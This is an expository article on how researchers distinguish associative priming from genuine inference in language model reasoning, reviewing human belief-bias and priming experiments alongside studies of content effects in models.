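# Separating associative priming from genuine inference in language model reasoning

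## What priming and inference are, and how a test can tell them apart

A language model is a computer program that continues text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When it solves a reasoning problem, it may have inferred the answer from the premises, in which case different premises would have led to a different answer. Or words in the problem may have primed related words, as "dog" primes "cat", and the related words happened to be right. Psychologists had to separate the effects of argument and content in people long before language models existed.

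A syllogism shows the difficulty well. It is an argument whose two premises and conclusion relate three categories. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, wrote one about cigarettes that comes in four versions, slightly reworded in this table:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
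| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

The conclusion of the version at the upper right is hard to believe, but it must be true if the premises are. If no addictive thing is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, those cheap cigarettes cannot be addictive. The version at the lower left has the same two premises and a conclusion that nobody doubts, but that conclusion does not follow. If every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, both premises could still hold and the conclusion would be false.

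A reader who skips the premises and accepts any conclusion that sounds true will correctly accept the upper-left version and correctly reject the lower-right one, as would a reader who works through the logic. The two readers answer differently only on the other diagonal, where belief and logic conflict. When belief and logic agree, a correct answer therefore doesn't show how the reader reached it, and someone who never read the premises could get full marks on a test made up entirely of such problems.

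### The terms

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Plausibility, or believability, is how well a statement fits what people know or believe about the world, apart from any argument for it. It comes in degrees, but experimenters often need a yes-or-no label. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, count a statement as plausible if it is true in the actual world.

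Semantic priming means that encountering one word or idea makes related ones easier to retrieve, or more likely to appear in what a person or model produces next. In a typical experiment, a person decides whether a string of letters is a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* gives the example of someone who recognises "cursor" faster than "toaster" after reading "mouse". A common explanation is spreading activation, which *Positive mood enhances accessibility of unrelated concepts in the first language* describes as a process in a network of concepts, in which activating one concept temporarily lowers the threshold for activating its neighbours. This process involves no argument from "mouse" to "cursor".

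Associative influence is any effect of content on an answer that comes from relatedness, whether or not the content supports the answer. The definition includes content that supports the answer because related material is often relevant too, and an answer can be both associative and correct.

Inference is reaching a conclusion in a way that depends on the content of the premises and how they connect. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) distinguishes inference from association by how each can change. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that every yellow one was part of a prank, will stop inferring "yellow" from "banana". An association between the two would remain, and would weaken only if the person repeatedly encountered bananas and yellow things separately.

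*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies a similar idea to people and models. The right response to each stimulus depends on a hidden context that switches without warning. A learner with only separate links between stimuli and responses has to relearn them gradually, but a learner who infers that the context has changed can, after one error, respond correctly to stimuli that have not yet appeared since the switch. The paper counts inference as present only when accuracy on the trial right after that first error is above chance, and it finds such sessions in both humans and models.

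Some philosophers require more than this to call something inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves require a logical rule that is built into the system and responds to the structure of the thoughts involved. Cameron Buckner requires less, treating inference as a refined form of association, a judgment that the present case resembles earlier ones. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) compare these views in *How LLMs Might Think*. They argue that language models, if they think at all, only associate, because a model's transitions can be changed only in the ways one would change an association. In *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, Natarajan also denies that models genuinely reason, arguing that following a rule means treating some answers as correct and not merely as likely. Either position could be true even if a model scored perfectly on every test of syllogisms.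 The thinner definition leaves that dispute open, but an experimenter can check whether a model meets it by changing the premises and observing the answer.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in the training text, the text so far is the context and the token that comes next is the target (*Reinforcement Pre-Training*, 2025). When the model makes mistakes, training adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). To answer a question, the trained model produces one token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

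In direct answering, the model answers without writing any reasoning first. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, and a user can often get one just by asking. Reasoning models are trained further to write a long chain of thought. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), this training mostly rewards the final answer rather than the wording of the steps. The steps can still affect the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point.

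How a model was trained does not determine what it now computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a network of weighted connections can implement an ordinary rule-following computer. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, takes the success of deep learning as a reason to reject the old argument that associative mechanisms are too limited. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, come close to settling the question from the training method when they argue that models generate text from learned associations and do not perform abductive inference, which is reasoning to the best explanation. But a model trained only to predict text might have learned which words go together, procedures that track validity, or a mixture that varies with the problem, and it takes experiments to find out which.

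### Measuring the pull of content

A content effect is a change in reasoning accuracy caused by what a problem is about when its logical form is unchanged. Belief bias is the particular content effect in which people or models accept arguments with believable conclusions too readily and others too rarely. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure it with a single number. Let $A$ be accuracy on one of the four cells of the cigarette table, with $V$ or $I$ for valid or invalid and $B$ or $U$ for believable or unbelievable:

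$$CE = \frac{1}{2}\Big[(A_{VB} - A_{VU}) + (A_{IU} - A_{IB})\Big]$$

The first difference measures how much a believable conclusion helps on valid arguments, which should be accepted. The second measures how much an unbelievable conclusion helps on invalid arguments, which should be rejected.

Suppose a hypothetical model correctly judges 95% of valid-believable arguments, 70% of valid-unbelievable, 90% of invalid-unbelievable and 55% of invalid-believable. The accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable arguments is 0.25 for valid arguments and 0.35 for invalid ones, so the content effect, which is the average of the two, is 0.30. If the four groups are the same size, overall accuracy is 77.5%, which is respectable but doesn't show which groups the errors are in.

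A value of 1 means that the model judges by plausibility alone. It accepts every believable conclusion, rejects every unbelievable one and is right half the time. A value of 0 means that the model accepts believable and unbelievable conclusions equally often on average. A model can score 0 while reasoning badly, for example by answering "valid" to everything or guessing at random. The two differences can also cancel. If a model gets 90% of believable problems right and 70% of unbelievable ones, among both valid and invalid arguments, content affects its accuracy, but the differences are 0.20 and −0.20 and the formula gives 0. The score is therefore of little use without the four accuracies it is calculated from.

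A high content effect shows that something besides the argument's form affects the answer, but not whether the cause is priming between related words or a stored fact. All four cigarette arguments use the same three terms, and the two conclusions use the same words in a different order but differ in whether they match a belief about the world. Identifying the cause takes other experiments.

The term "content effect" also refers to more than one measure. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition for systems that judge syllogisms, used 960 syllogisms, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes as balanced across the same four groups. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that the competition's content effect also includes gaps in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those from the formula above.

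### Four ways to intervene

Experimenters have four main ways to distinguish priming from inference. Each changes one thing that should affect one process more than the other.

The method behind the cigarette table is to change the content while keeping the form. Natarajan repeats a simpler example from earlier work on language models, the statement that if seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas. A second version swaps the seas and the puddles, and a third replaces them with "vuffs" and "feps", but the logical step stays the same. If accuracy drops when the statement contradicts common knowledge, it depended partly on content. If accuracy holds up with invented words, familiar associations between those words cannot explain it, because there are none. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result of this kind for 11 models whose weights are public.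 Given two relationships among three people or things, such as who is older than whom, sufficiently large models could usually work out an unstated one, and they did as well when synthetic names replaced the familiar ones.

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because new words change more than the meaning. People recognise common words and short words faster, as *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* notes, and made-up words are the least common of all. Content may also change how someone reads the premises. On one account that Evans and colleagues discuss, people who see "All A are B" often assume that all B are A as well, but they don't make this mistake with "All dogs are animals". Someone who misreads a premise this way could reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong conclusion. Evans and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using only "No" and "Some"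 premises, which mean the same in either direction. Steady accuracy is also hard to interpret, because some shortcuts ignore content. One of these, known as the atmosphere effect, is to pick whichever conclusion repeats the "some" and "not" of the premises.

The second method is to add a distractor, which is material that does not bear on the problem's solution, such as a sentence about a violin in a question about a shopkeeper's change. Since the sentence supports no answer, any drift towards music in the model's output is associative influence. This effect, in which an irrelevant concept shifts the output towards related things, is called semantic leakage. But a model that goes wrong with the distractor may have been calculating properly without it. The model may also have treated the sentence as a premise, which is reasonable because most sentences in most problems are relevant. Extra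 length might also do harm whatever the subject, so the experiment needs a comparison with filler of the same length about something else.

If a model writes out a chain of thought, an experimenter can delete steps, plant an error, shuffle the sentences or substitute other text, and then have the model answer from the result. Korbak and colleagues list this among the ways to test whether the written reasoning has any causal role, and they suggest that if the answer rarely changes, the text may be closer to a performance. Shuffling is especially useful for separating priming from inference because it keeps the words but disrupts the order that connects them. A model that does just as well on shuffled steps may be using them as a source of helpful words, though it may also be putting them back in order. If the answer stays the same after every step is deleted, the model may still have reached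 it by inference that it didn't write down. If the answer changes, the text mattered, but perhaps only because damaged text is unlike the model's training data.

The most direct intervention changes the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues average these over the arguments that a model judges valid and subtract the average over those it judges invalid:

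$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}$$

The result is a direction in activation space, called a steering vector, that pushes the model towards answering "valid" when added to its activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues built a second vector from the model's judgments of whether statements are true, and applied this plausibility vector while the model was judging validity. Many of the judgments flipped, so whatever represents plausibility at that layer can also control the verdict on validity. This is causal evidence, which accuracy scores alone cannot provide. However, the intervention is artificial, and the model's own processing may seldom produce a similar change. Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked only at the last token before the judgment, and they leave open why the models came to mix the two properties.

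### Retrieved facts and prior knowledge

None of these experiments should treat association and inference as mutually exclusive. Most inferences need facts that the premises leave out, and something has to bring those facts to mind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine someone so absorbed in a book that they barely notice the door of the flat opening, yet they come to believe that their roommate is home. A nosy landlord opens the door more often than the roommate does, so association alone would have suggested the landlord. But the landlord is abroad, and once the person retrieves that fact, the conclusion follows. Similarly, on their account, someone who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is inferring only if they use the knowledge that red things are coloured. Priming could well be what makes such knowledge available in time.

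Inference can also turn into association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a person who draws the same inference often enough may come to associate its premises directly with its conclusion. A quick answer to a familiar argument could therefore come from either process. An experiment can establish whether the answer still changes when the premises do.

It is also rational to use what one already knows. Anyone who read the argument for non-addictive cigarettes in a newspaper would be right to resist it. They could reason that since the argument is valid and its conclusion false, at least one premise must be false, which is itself a good inference. Relying on belief is an error only when the task rules it out. Evans and colleagues told their participants to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed, which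 made the facts about real cigarettes irrelevant. A user who asks a model whether an argument is any good has given no such instruction. If the model answers "no" to a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, it may have given the more useful reply, and an experimenter who scored it as biased would be judging it as the answer to a question the user didn't ask.

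## Belief bias and semantic priming in people

The students who judged the cigarette arguments only had to say whether each conclusion followed from what they had read. But the content influenced their answers, and psychologists still disagree about why.

### The 1983 experiments

In their first experiment, Evans and colleagues gave 24 undergraduates four problems each, one from each cell of the table. They placed the premises in passages of about 80 words that read like newspaper articles. One passage mentioned that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are. Students had to say whether it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. This conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. The researchers rotated the topics across the four kinds of problem so that no topic could favour one kind.

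Two more experiments used the same basic design. The table gives the percentage of students who accepted the conclusion.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Logic also affected the students' judgments. In the first experiment, when the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and only 8% of invalid ones. A believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and 84 points for invalid ones, so belief mattered more when the argument was invalid. The later experiments showed the same pattern, although it fell just short of statistical significance in the third. By the formula in the previous section, the content effects in the three experiments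 are about 0.65, 0.39 and 0.50.

The later experiments also tested more mundane explanations. In the second, one group read the premises without a passage and another did not have to explain its answers, but neither change made a significant difference. The third removed a verbal cue. In the earlier problems, "some" had applied to the same term in the premises and the conclusion only when the argument was valid, so students could have scored well by matching words. Without the cue, students still accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones. The third experiment also gave students stricter instructions to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but belief bias remained large.

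Belief might matter more for invalid arguments because people check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. Or they might check it every time, but let belief decide when they are unsure what to do because the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. The believable conclusions may also just have been more extreme. A separate group of raters had put them near the top of a seven-point scale, but had put the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

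Some students thought aloud as they worked, and their transcripts are evidence against the idea that people check only unwelcome conclusions. In about a quarter of these transcripts, the student went from the premises to the conclusion. Students who did so rejected 30% of the valid but unbelievable conclusions, compared with 70% for those who mentioned only the conclusion. But they also accepted 54% of the invalid but believable conclusions, so belief affected even people who were visibly working from the premises. Evans and colleagues concluded that the spoken explanations were partly the basis of the answers and partly rationalisations.

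Individual students were also not consistently logical or illogical. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other.

### The card problem

Content can also help people reason. In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The right choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970) pooled results from 128 people and found that only 5 chose exactly those two cards. Most chose E and 4, or E alone.

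Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students in Florida a version about drinking. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards stood for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none of the 40 solved an abstract version.

Griggs and Cox suggested that the familiar rule had reminded students of actual cases, such as under-age drinkers, which they then used as counterexamples. If so, the students relied partly on memory when they seemed to be using logic. But Cheng and Holyoak (1985) found that 61% of people solved a version with almost no content, in which anyone who takes "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". Only 19% solved the ordinary card version. Nobody has memories of action A, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The permission rule also changes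 the task, from testing whether a rule is true to catching people who break it. An everyday version of a logic problem may therefore differ from the abstract one in its task as well as its wording.

### How one word speeds up another

The content of syllogisms and card tasks also carries facts about the world, so these tasks cannot isolate the effect of relatedness. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) used a task in which relatedness did not affect the right answer. They showed people two strings of letters at once and asked them to answer "yes" only if both were words. People took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs such as "bread" and "butter", and 940 for unassociated pairs such as "bread" and "doctor". In a second experiment, people judged whether the two strings were both words or both non-words, as opposed to one of each. They took 1,055 milliseconds on average for associated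 word pairs and 1,172 for unassociated ones. Since "butter" is a word whatever appears beside it, the time saved was purely an effect of association.

Collins and Loftus (1975) explained such results with a theory of spreading activation. In their network, the links between concepts vary in strength, and concepts that share many properties are joined by many links. When someone reads "bread", activation spreads along the links to "butter" and then to other concepts, weakening with distance. The activation fades with time or when the person turns to something else.

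Their theory, the best-known theory of priming, treats finding that two ideas are related and judging how they are related as separate steps. When someone considers whether a bat is a bird, activation spreads from both concepts and adds up where the two paths meet. If the total passes a threshold, the person has found a connection. A separate decision process then weighs the evidence for and against until there is enough to settle on an answer. Most people answer "no", even though bats and birds have a lot in common.

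### Automatic and expected priming

A related word might also speed up a response because people deliberately prepare for what is likely to follow. Someone who sees "bird", for example, may expect the name of a bird. Neely (1977) separated this expectation from automatic priming by putting the two in conflict. He told participants that they should usually expect part of a building, such as "door", after the word "body", and a kind of bird after "bird". He also varied the delay between the start of the first word and that of the second, from 250 to 2,000 milliseconds. The table compares responses with those that followed a neutral row of Xs.

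| First word and target | Related? | Expected? | After 250 ms | After 2,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, robin | yes | yes | faster | faster |
| body, door | no | yes | no benefit | faster |
| body, heart | yes | no | faster | slower |
| bird, arm | no | no | little change | slower |

At the short delay, participants responded faster only to related words. "Body" sped up responses to "heart" even though they had good reason not to expect it. By the long delay, their expectations mattered more than relatedness, so they responded faster to "door" and more slowly to "heart". Neely concluded that automatic priming is fast, needs no intention and does not slow responses to other words, while expectation takes time to build and slows responses when it is wrong.

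Word-level priming is a dependable finding. Hutchison and colleagues (2013) collected word judgments and reading-aloud times from 768 people for more than 1,600 target words and found clear priming on average. Heyman and colleagues (2018) reported that the effect for any particular pair of words is much less stable, so experimenters need to average over many pairs.

Claims that primes change social behaviour have fared much worse. Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed the walk with infrared sensors and found no effect. In a second experiment, they found slower walking when the experimenters expected the primed participants to be slow. In 2018, a joint replication by 23 laboratories tested another well-known claim, that thinking about professors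 improves people's scores on trivia questions, and found a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point. These failures make it unsafe to assume that a measurable effect on word recognition will carry through to a complex decision. They don't cast doubt on the faster recognition of "butter" after "bread", which involves a much shorter path from prime to response.

### Fast belief and slow logic

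Neely's distinction resembles the broader one in dual-process theories between Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Type 1 processes run automatically, while Type 2 processes need working memory, the limited store that holds information while someone uses it. In the most common version of these theories, a Type 1 process quickly produces an answer based on belief, and slower Type 2 reasoning sometimes replaces it.

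If that is right, hurrying people should make them rely more on belief. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) gave some participants only 10 seconds for each syllogism, and these participants showed substantially more belief bias and gave fewer logically correct answers than those with no time limit.

Later results fit the theory less well. *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias* (Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2009 study in which shorter presentation times did not increase belief bias, and a 2017 study in which extra time may have increased it. Under tight time limits, people in the 2017 study could also judge whether arguments made of nonsense words were valid, so logical reasoning is not always slow.

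More direct evidence comes from asking people to ignore logic. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) gave 45 students problems such as this one: if a child is happy, then it cries; suppose a child is happy; does it follow that the child cries? The logical answer is "yes", but the believable answer is "no". Students judged validity on half the trials and believability on the rest. On simple problems like this, conflict between logic and belief cut accuracy by 30 points when students judged believability (from 93% to 63%) and by 24 points when they judged validity (from 97% to 73%). If people always processed belief first, logic should have interfered little with their judgments of believability. On a harder form of argument, the two kinds of interference did not differ significantly. Trippas and colleagues argue that people process logic and belief in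 parallel, and that whichever is simpler in a given problem interferes more with the other.

Schubert and colleagues found something similar when they compared individuals. More intelligent participants had more trouble judging believability when it conflicted with logic, perhaps because a logical answer came to them quickly and interfered with the judgment.

Time pressure may not switch people from one type of thinking to another at all. Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, taught people how each of five lights in a chain depended on its neighbour. They then asked about all pairs of lights, including pairs that people had not seen together. Some participants had five seconds per question. No light was more likely to be on than off, so nobody could fall back on a plausible guess. If hurried people had stopped reasoning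 in steps, their accuracy should have collapsed to chance for distant lights and stayed high for neighbours. Instead it also fell substantially for neighbours, as though each step had become less reliable. With an error probability of $p$ per step and $n$ steps, the chance of a correct answer in this model is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1 + (1-2p)^n}{2}$$

because two errors cancel out. A person who errs on one step in ten would be right 90% of the time for neighbouring lights and about 76% of the time for lights three steps apart. The experiment says little about belief bias itself, since its lights carried no beliefs, but it does mean that a worse answer under pressure need not come from association.

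Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend the two-type distinction against critics, some of whom argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules. Even if the distinction holds, it does not connect belief bias to Neely's automatic priming, because the believable and unbelievable conclusions about cigarettes use the same words.

### Willingness to accept and ability to reason

In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that belief changes only how willing people are to say "valid", not how they reason. The accounts above are all attempts to explain how belief changes reasoning.

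Their argument uses signal detection theory, a way of separating how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Suppose each argument strikes a reader as having a certain strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader accepts any argument whose strength exceeds a threshold. Let $H$ be the proportion of valid arguments that the reader accepts and $F$ the proportion of invalid ones. If strength follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the reader's sensitivity, or ability to tell valid from invalid, is

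$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d'$ alone.

The table describes a hypothetical reader who has a lower threshold for believable conclusions and the same sensitivity throughout.

| Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Gap | $d'$ |
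|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 98% | 69% | 29 points | 1.5 |
| Unbelievable | 69% | 16% | 53 points | 1.5 |

Anyone who compared the gaps would conclude that this person reasons better about unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists drew that conclusion from real data for nearly three decades. The content effect, which is the average rise in acceptance when a conclusion is believable, has a related limitation. It is 0.41 here even though this person's sensitivity has not changed.

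To test their claim, Dube and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer, which let them plot $H$ against $F$ at several levels of confidence. The points formed a curve, as signal detection theory predicts, and the curve was the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions. Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that "valid" or "invalid" answers without confidence ratings fit a straight line, which the older methods assume. In their reanalysis, a rival model fit the data better, and belief bias was more than a change in people's willingness to answer "valid".

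Klauer and Kellen also raised a problem of interpretation. A believable conclusion might make every argument seem stronger, valid or not, without changing the threshold for accepting it. In the standard model, this produces exactly the same answers as a lower threshold. To try to separate the two explanations, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, gave one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. If belief changed apparent strength, each group should have set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the groups should have accepted similar proportions. The believable group accepted more, as usually happens when each person sees both kinds of conclusion. This result favours a shift in threshold, but the test assumes that people adjust to the arguments in front of them. Everyone had begun with the same four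 abstract practice problems, and some may have kept the threshold they set there.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, combined 22 sets of data from 993 people. Using a measure of sensitivity that allows the two spreads to differ, they found values of 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. They also found that $d'$ is usually adequate without confidence ratings, so researchers can use it to reanalyse older experiments. The 1983 percentages still give a higher $d'$ for unbelievable conclusions, about 1.4 against 0.7 for believable ones in the largest experiment. But those percentages pool many students who each judged one argument per cell, and Trippas and colleagues show that pooling can distort the result. Two people who each have a $d'$ of 1 but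 different thresholds can have a combined $d'$ of 0.76.

The overall result has exceptions. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that belief affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, the effect on accuracy also depended on higher cognitive ability and unlimited time. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people had to pick the valid one of two syllogisms, so a general readiness to say "valid" could not help. They showed no belief bias when they could see both syllogisms in full, but when they could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Most belief bias in people therefore seems to be a change in their willingness to say "valid", but belief can also alter the quality of reasoning for some problems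 and some people.

### When belief ought to count

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater question the standard by which these answers count as errors. They argue that everyday reasoning is probabilistic because people are rarely certain of their premises. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues likewise reject the assumption that people either reason logically or are led away from logic by their beliefs.

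Probability does place a constraint on valid arguments. If a conclusion $C$ follows from premises $P_1$ and $P_2$, it can be false only when at least one premise is false, so

$$P(\text{not } C) \le P(\text{not } P_1) + P(\text{not } P_2)$$

If someone gives "some cigarettes are not addictive" a probability of 5%, their doubts about the two premises must add up to at least 95%, which is good reason to resist the argument.

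Oaksford and Chater (1994) similarly defended the common mistake on the card problem. Suppose someone wants to find out whether eating tripe makes people ill. Asking ill people what they ate is useful, even though it corresponds to turning over the 4. Asking healthy people corresponds to turning over the 7 and would mostly waste time, because few people eat tripe and most people are well. If people treat the cards as a sample from a larger set where vowels and even numbers are similarly rare, choosing E and 4 is a sensible way to gather evidence.

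This defence works less well for the invalid arguments that students accepted. A believable conclusion may well be probable given the passage and everything else a student knows, but the question was whether it followed from the passage. In the third 1983 experiment, which stressed that point, students still accepted 67% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Either they could not set their beliefs aside, or they were still judging whether the conclusion was likely to be true.

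### Using the human experiments to study models

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* takes its prediction about models directly from the 1983 results, and the experimental designs transfer easily. From a model's acceptance rates on the four kinds of argument, a researcher can calculate its sensitivity separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions. If only the threshold moves, the model can still distinguish valid from invalid arguments, and changing the instructions or scoring might correct the bias. A fall in sensitivity would be more serious. The probability that a model assigns to "valid" could replace a person's confidence rating.

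Timing is harder to reproduce in a model. Neely could separate automatic priming from expectation because expectation takes several hundred milliseconds to form, and a model has no obvious equivalent of that delay. Making a model answer directly is an imperfect substitute for a 10-second limit because it also removes text that the model would otherwise have read back. Prystawski and Goodman tried another substitute for time pressure by taking a small model's predictions from its earlier layers, before it had finished processing each step.

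A model that accepted 92%, 46%, 92% and 8% of the four kinds of argument would match the students in the 1983 study, but that would not show that it reasons as they did. In people, a lower threshold for accepting believable arguments, a stronger impression of every believable argument, and a failure to check believable conclusions can all produce much the same percentages. After four decades, psychologists are still running experiments to distinguish these explanations.

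## Language models given syllogisms and card problems

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave language models and people the same logic problems, based on the human experiments. They wrote new problems because the classic ones might have appeared in the models' training text. They tested the human participants in 2023, and the journal *PNAS Nexus* published the final version in 2024.

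The five models were Chinchilla, a medium and a large version of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (the large version with extra training in following instructions) and GPT-3.5. All are now very old. They also answered directly. The researchers gave each model a fixed set of answers and calculated how likely it was to produce each one.

### The same problems for people and models

The easiest task was the comparison of seas and puddles described earlier. People and models mostly answered correctly, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on either group's accuracy.

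The second task used twelve sets of four syllogisms, arranged like the cigarette arguments. In one set, the valid and believable version was that no flowers are animals and all reptiles are animals, so no flowers are reptiles. People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, and they tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed. Validity affected the answers of people, GPT-3.5 and the two large PaLM models more when the conclusion was unbelievable, the pattern Evans and colleagues had found in 1983. Chinchilla and the medium PaLM 2 did not show this pattern, and their answers depended more on content than on validity.

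When the arguments used invented words, the PaLM models still distinguished valid from invalid ones fairly well, but GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla were strongly biased towards calling them all valid. GPT-3.5 may have needed familiar content to follow an argument, or the invented words may only have lowered its threshold for answering "valid".

The third task was a version of the card problem that required choosing exactly two of the four cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. One realistic rule was that skydivers must have a parachute, and its cards showed skydiving, mountain biking, a parachute and a wetsuit. One arbitrary rule was that a card with a plural word must also have a positive emotion.

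The first 625 participants scored so low on this task that the researchers recruited 360 more and offered them a bonus for a right answer. People overall still did not do significantly better than chance. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people, but they too did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although the difference fell just short of significance for Flan-PaLM 2 and the medium PaLM 2.

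People and models also made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, such as skydiving and the parachute, or both cards for one half of the rule. Models made fewer of these mistakes but more often chose a card to which the rule does not apply, such as mountain biking. Some models did better on rules about invented words, such as "bem" and "stope", than on arbitrary rules about real ones. Familiar associations cannot explain that success, but the invented rules may have been easier to apply because each card showed more or less of something.

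Some of these details depend on how the researchers scored the models. A model may assign a high probability to the words "this argument is valid" whatever the question is. In the syllogism and card tasks, the researchers corrected for this by comparing each answer's likelihood after the question with its likelihood after the instructions alone, and took the answer with the largest increase as the model's choice. Without the correction, several models called every syllogism valid, but the others still showed content effects. Content effects also remained on the card problem, but some models' mistakes looked more like people's. The evidence for content effects is therefore stronger than the evidence that models and people make different mistakes.

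Lampinen and colleagues also compared people's response times with the models' confidence, measured as the gap between the log-probabilities of a model's top two answers. Models were less confident when a conclusion contradicted common beliefs, even on the easy comparisons, where content had no significant effect on accuracy. After controlling for content and correctness, models were also less confident on the comparisons and syllogisms that took people longer. This link was barely significant for syllogisms and absent for the card problem. It might reflect a shared way of reasoning, but awkward wording could also slow people down and make models less confident.

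### Conditionals and obligations

Later researchers looked for content effects in other kinds of argument. Seals and Shalin (2024) found that models, like people, reason better about social situations than about other subjects, though the difference was smaller for models. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 on reasoning about obligation and permission. In one typical problem, the model must decide whether "you are not permitted to litter" implies that you must not litter. Some problems fitted common sense, some contradicted it (for example, by denying any obligation to care for one's children) and some used invented words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models answered directly.

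| Model | Fits common sense | Contradicts it | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 72 | 87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84 | 79 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 | 76 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 73 | 60 |
| Phi-4 | 88 | 76 | 84 |

The paper prints Phi-4's first two figures in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, and treats the model as an exception. The other models' scores imply that there were 200 problems of the first kind and 220 of each of the others. With those counts, Phi-4's figures match its overall accuracy of 82.5% only in the order shown here.

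The first group probably has fewer problems because it lacks one type of invalid argument, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. But even if GPT-4o had got 20 more problems wrong, it would have scored 85% on that group, well above 72%. Ordinary belief bias is also unlikely to explain the gap. Accepting believable conclusions too readily helps on valid arguments and hurts on invalid ones, so most of its effect would cancel out in these averages. Perhaps models misread strange rules more often.

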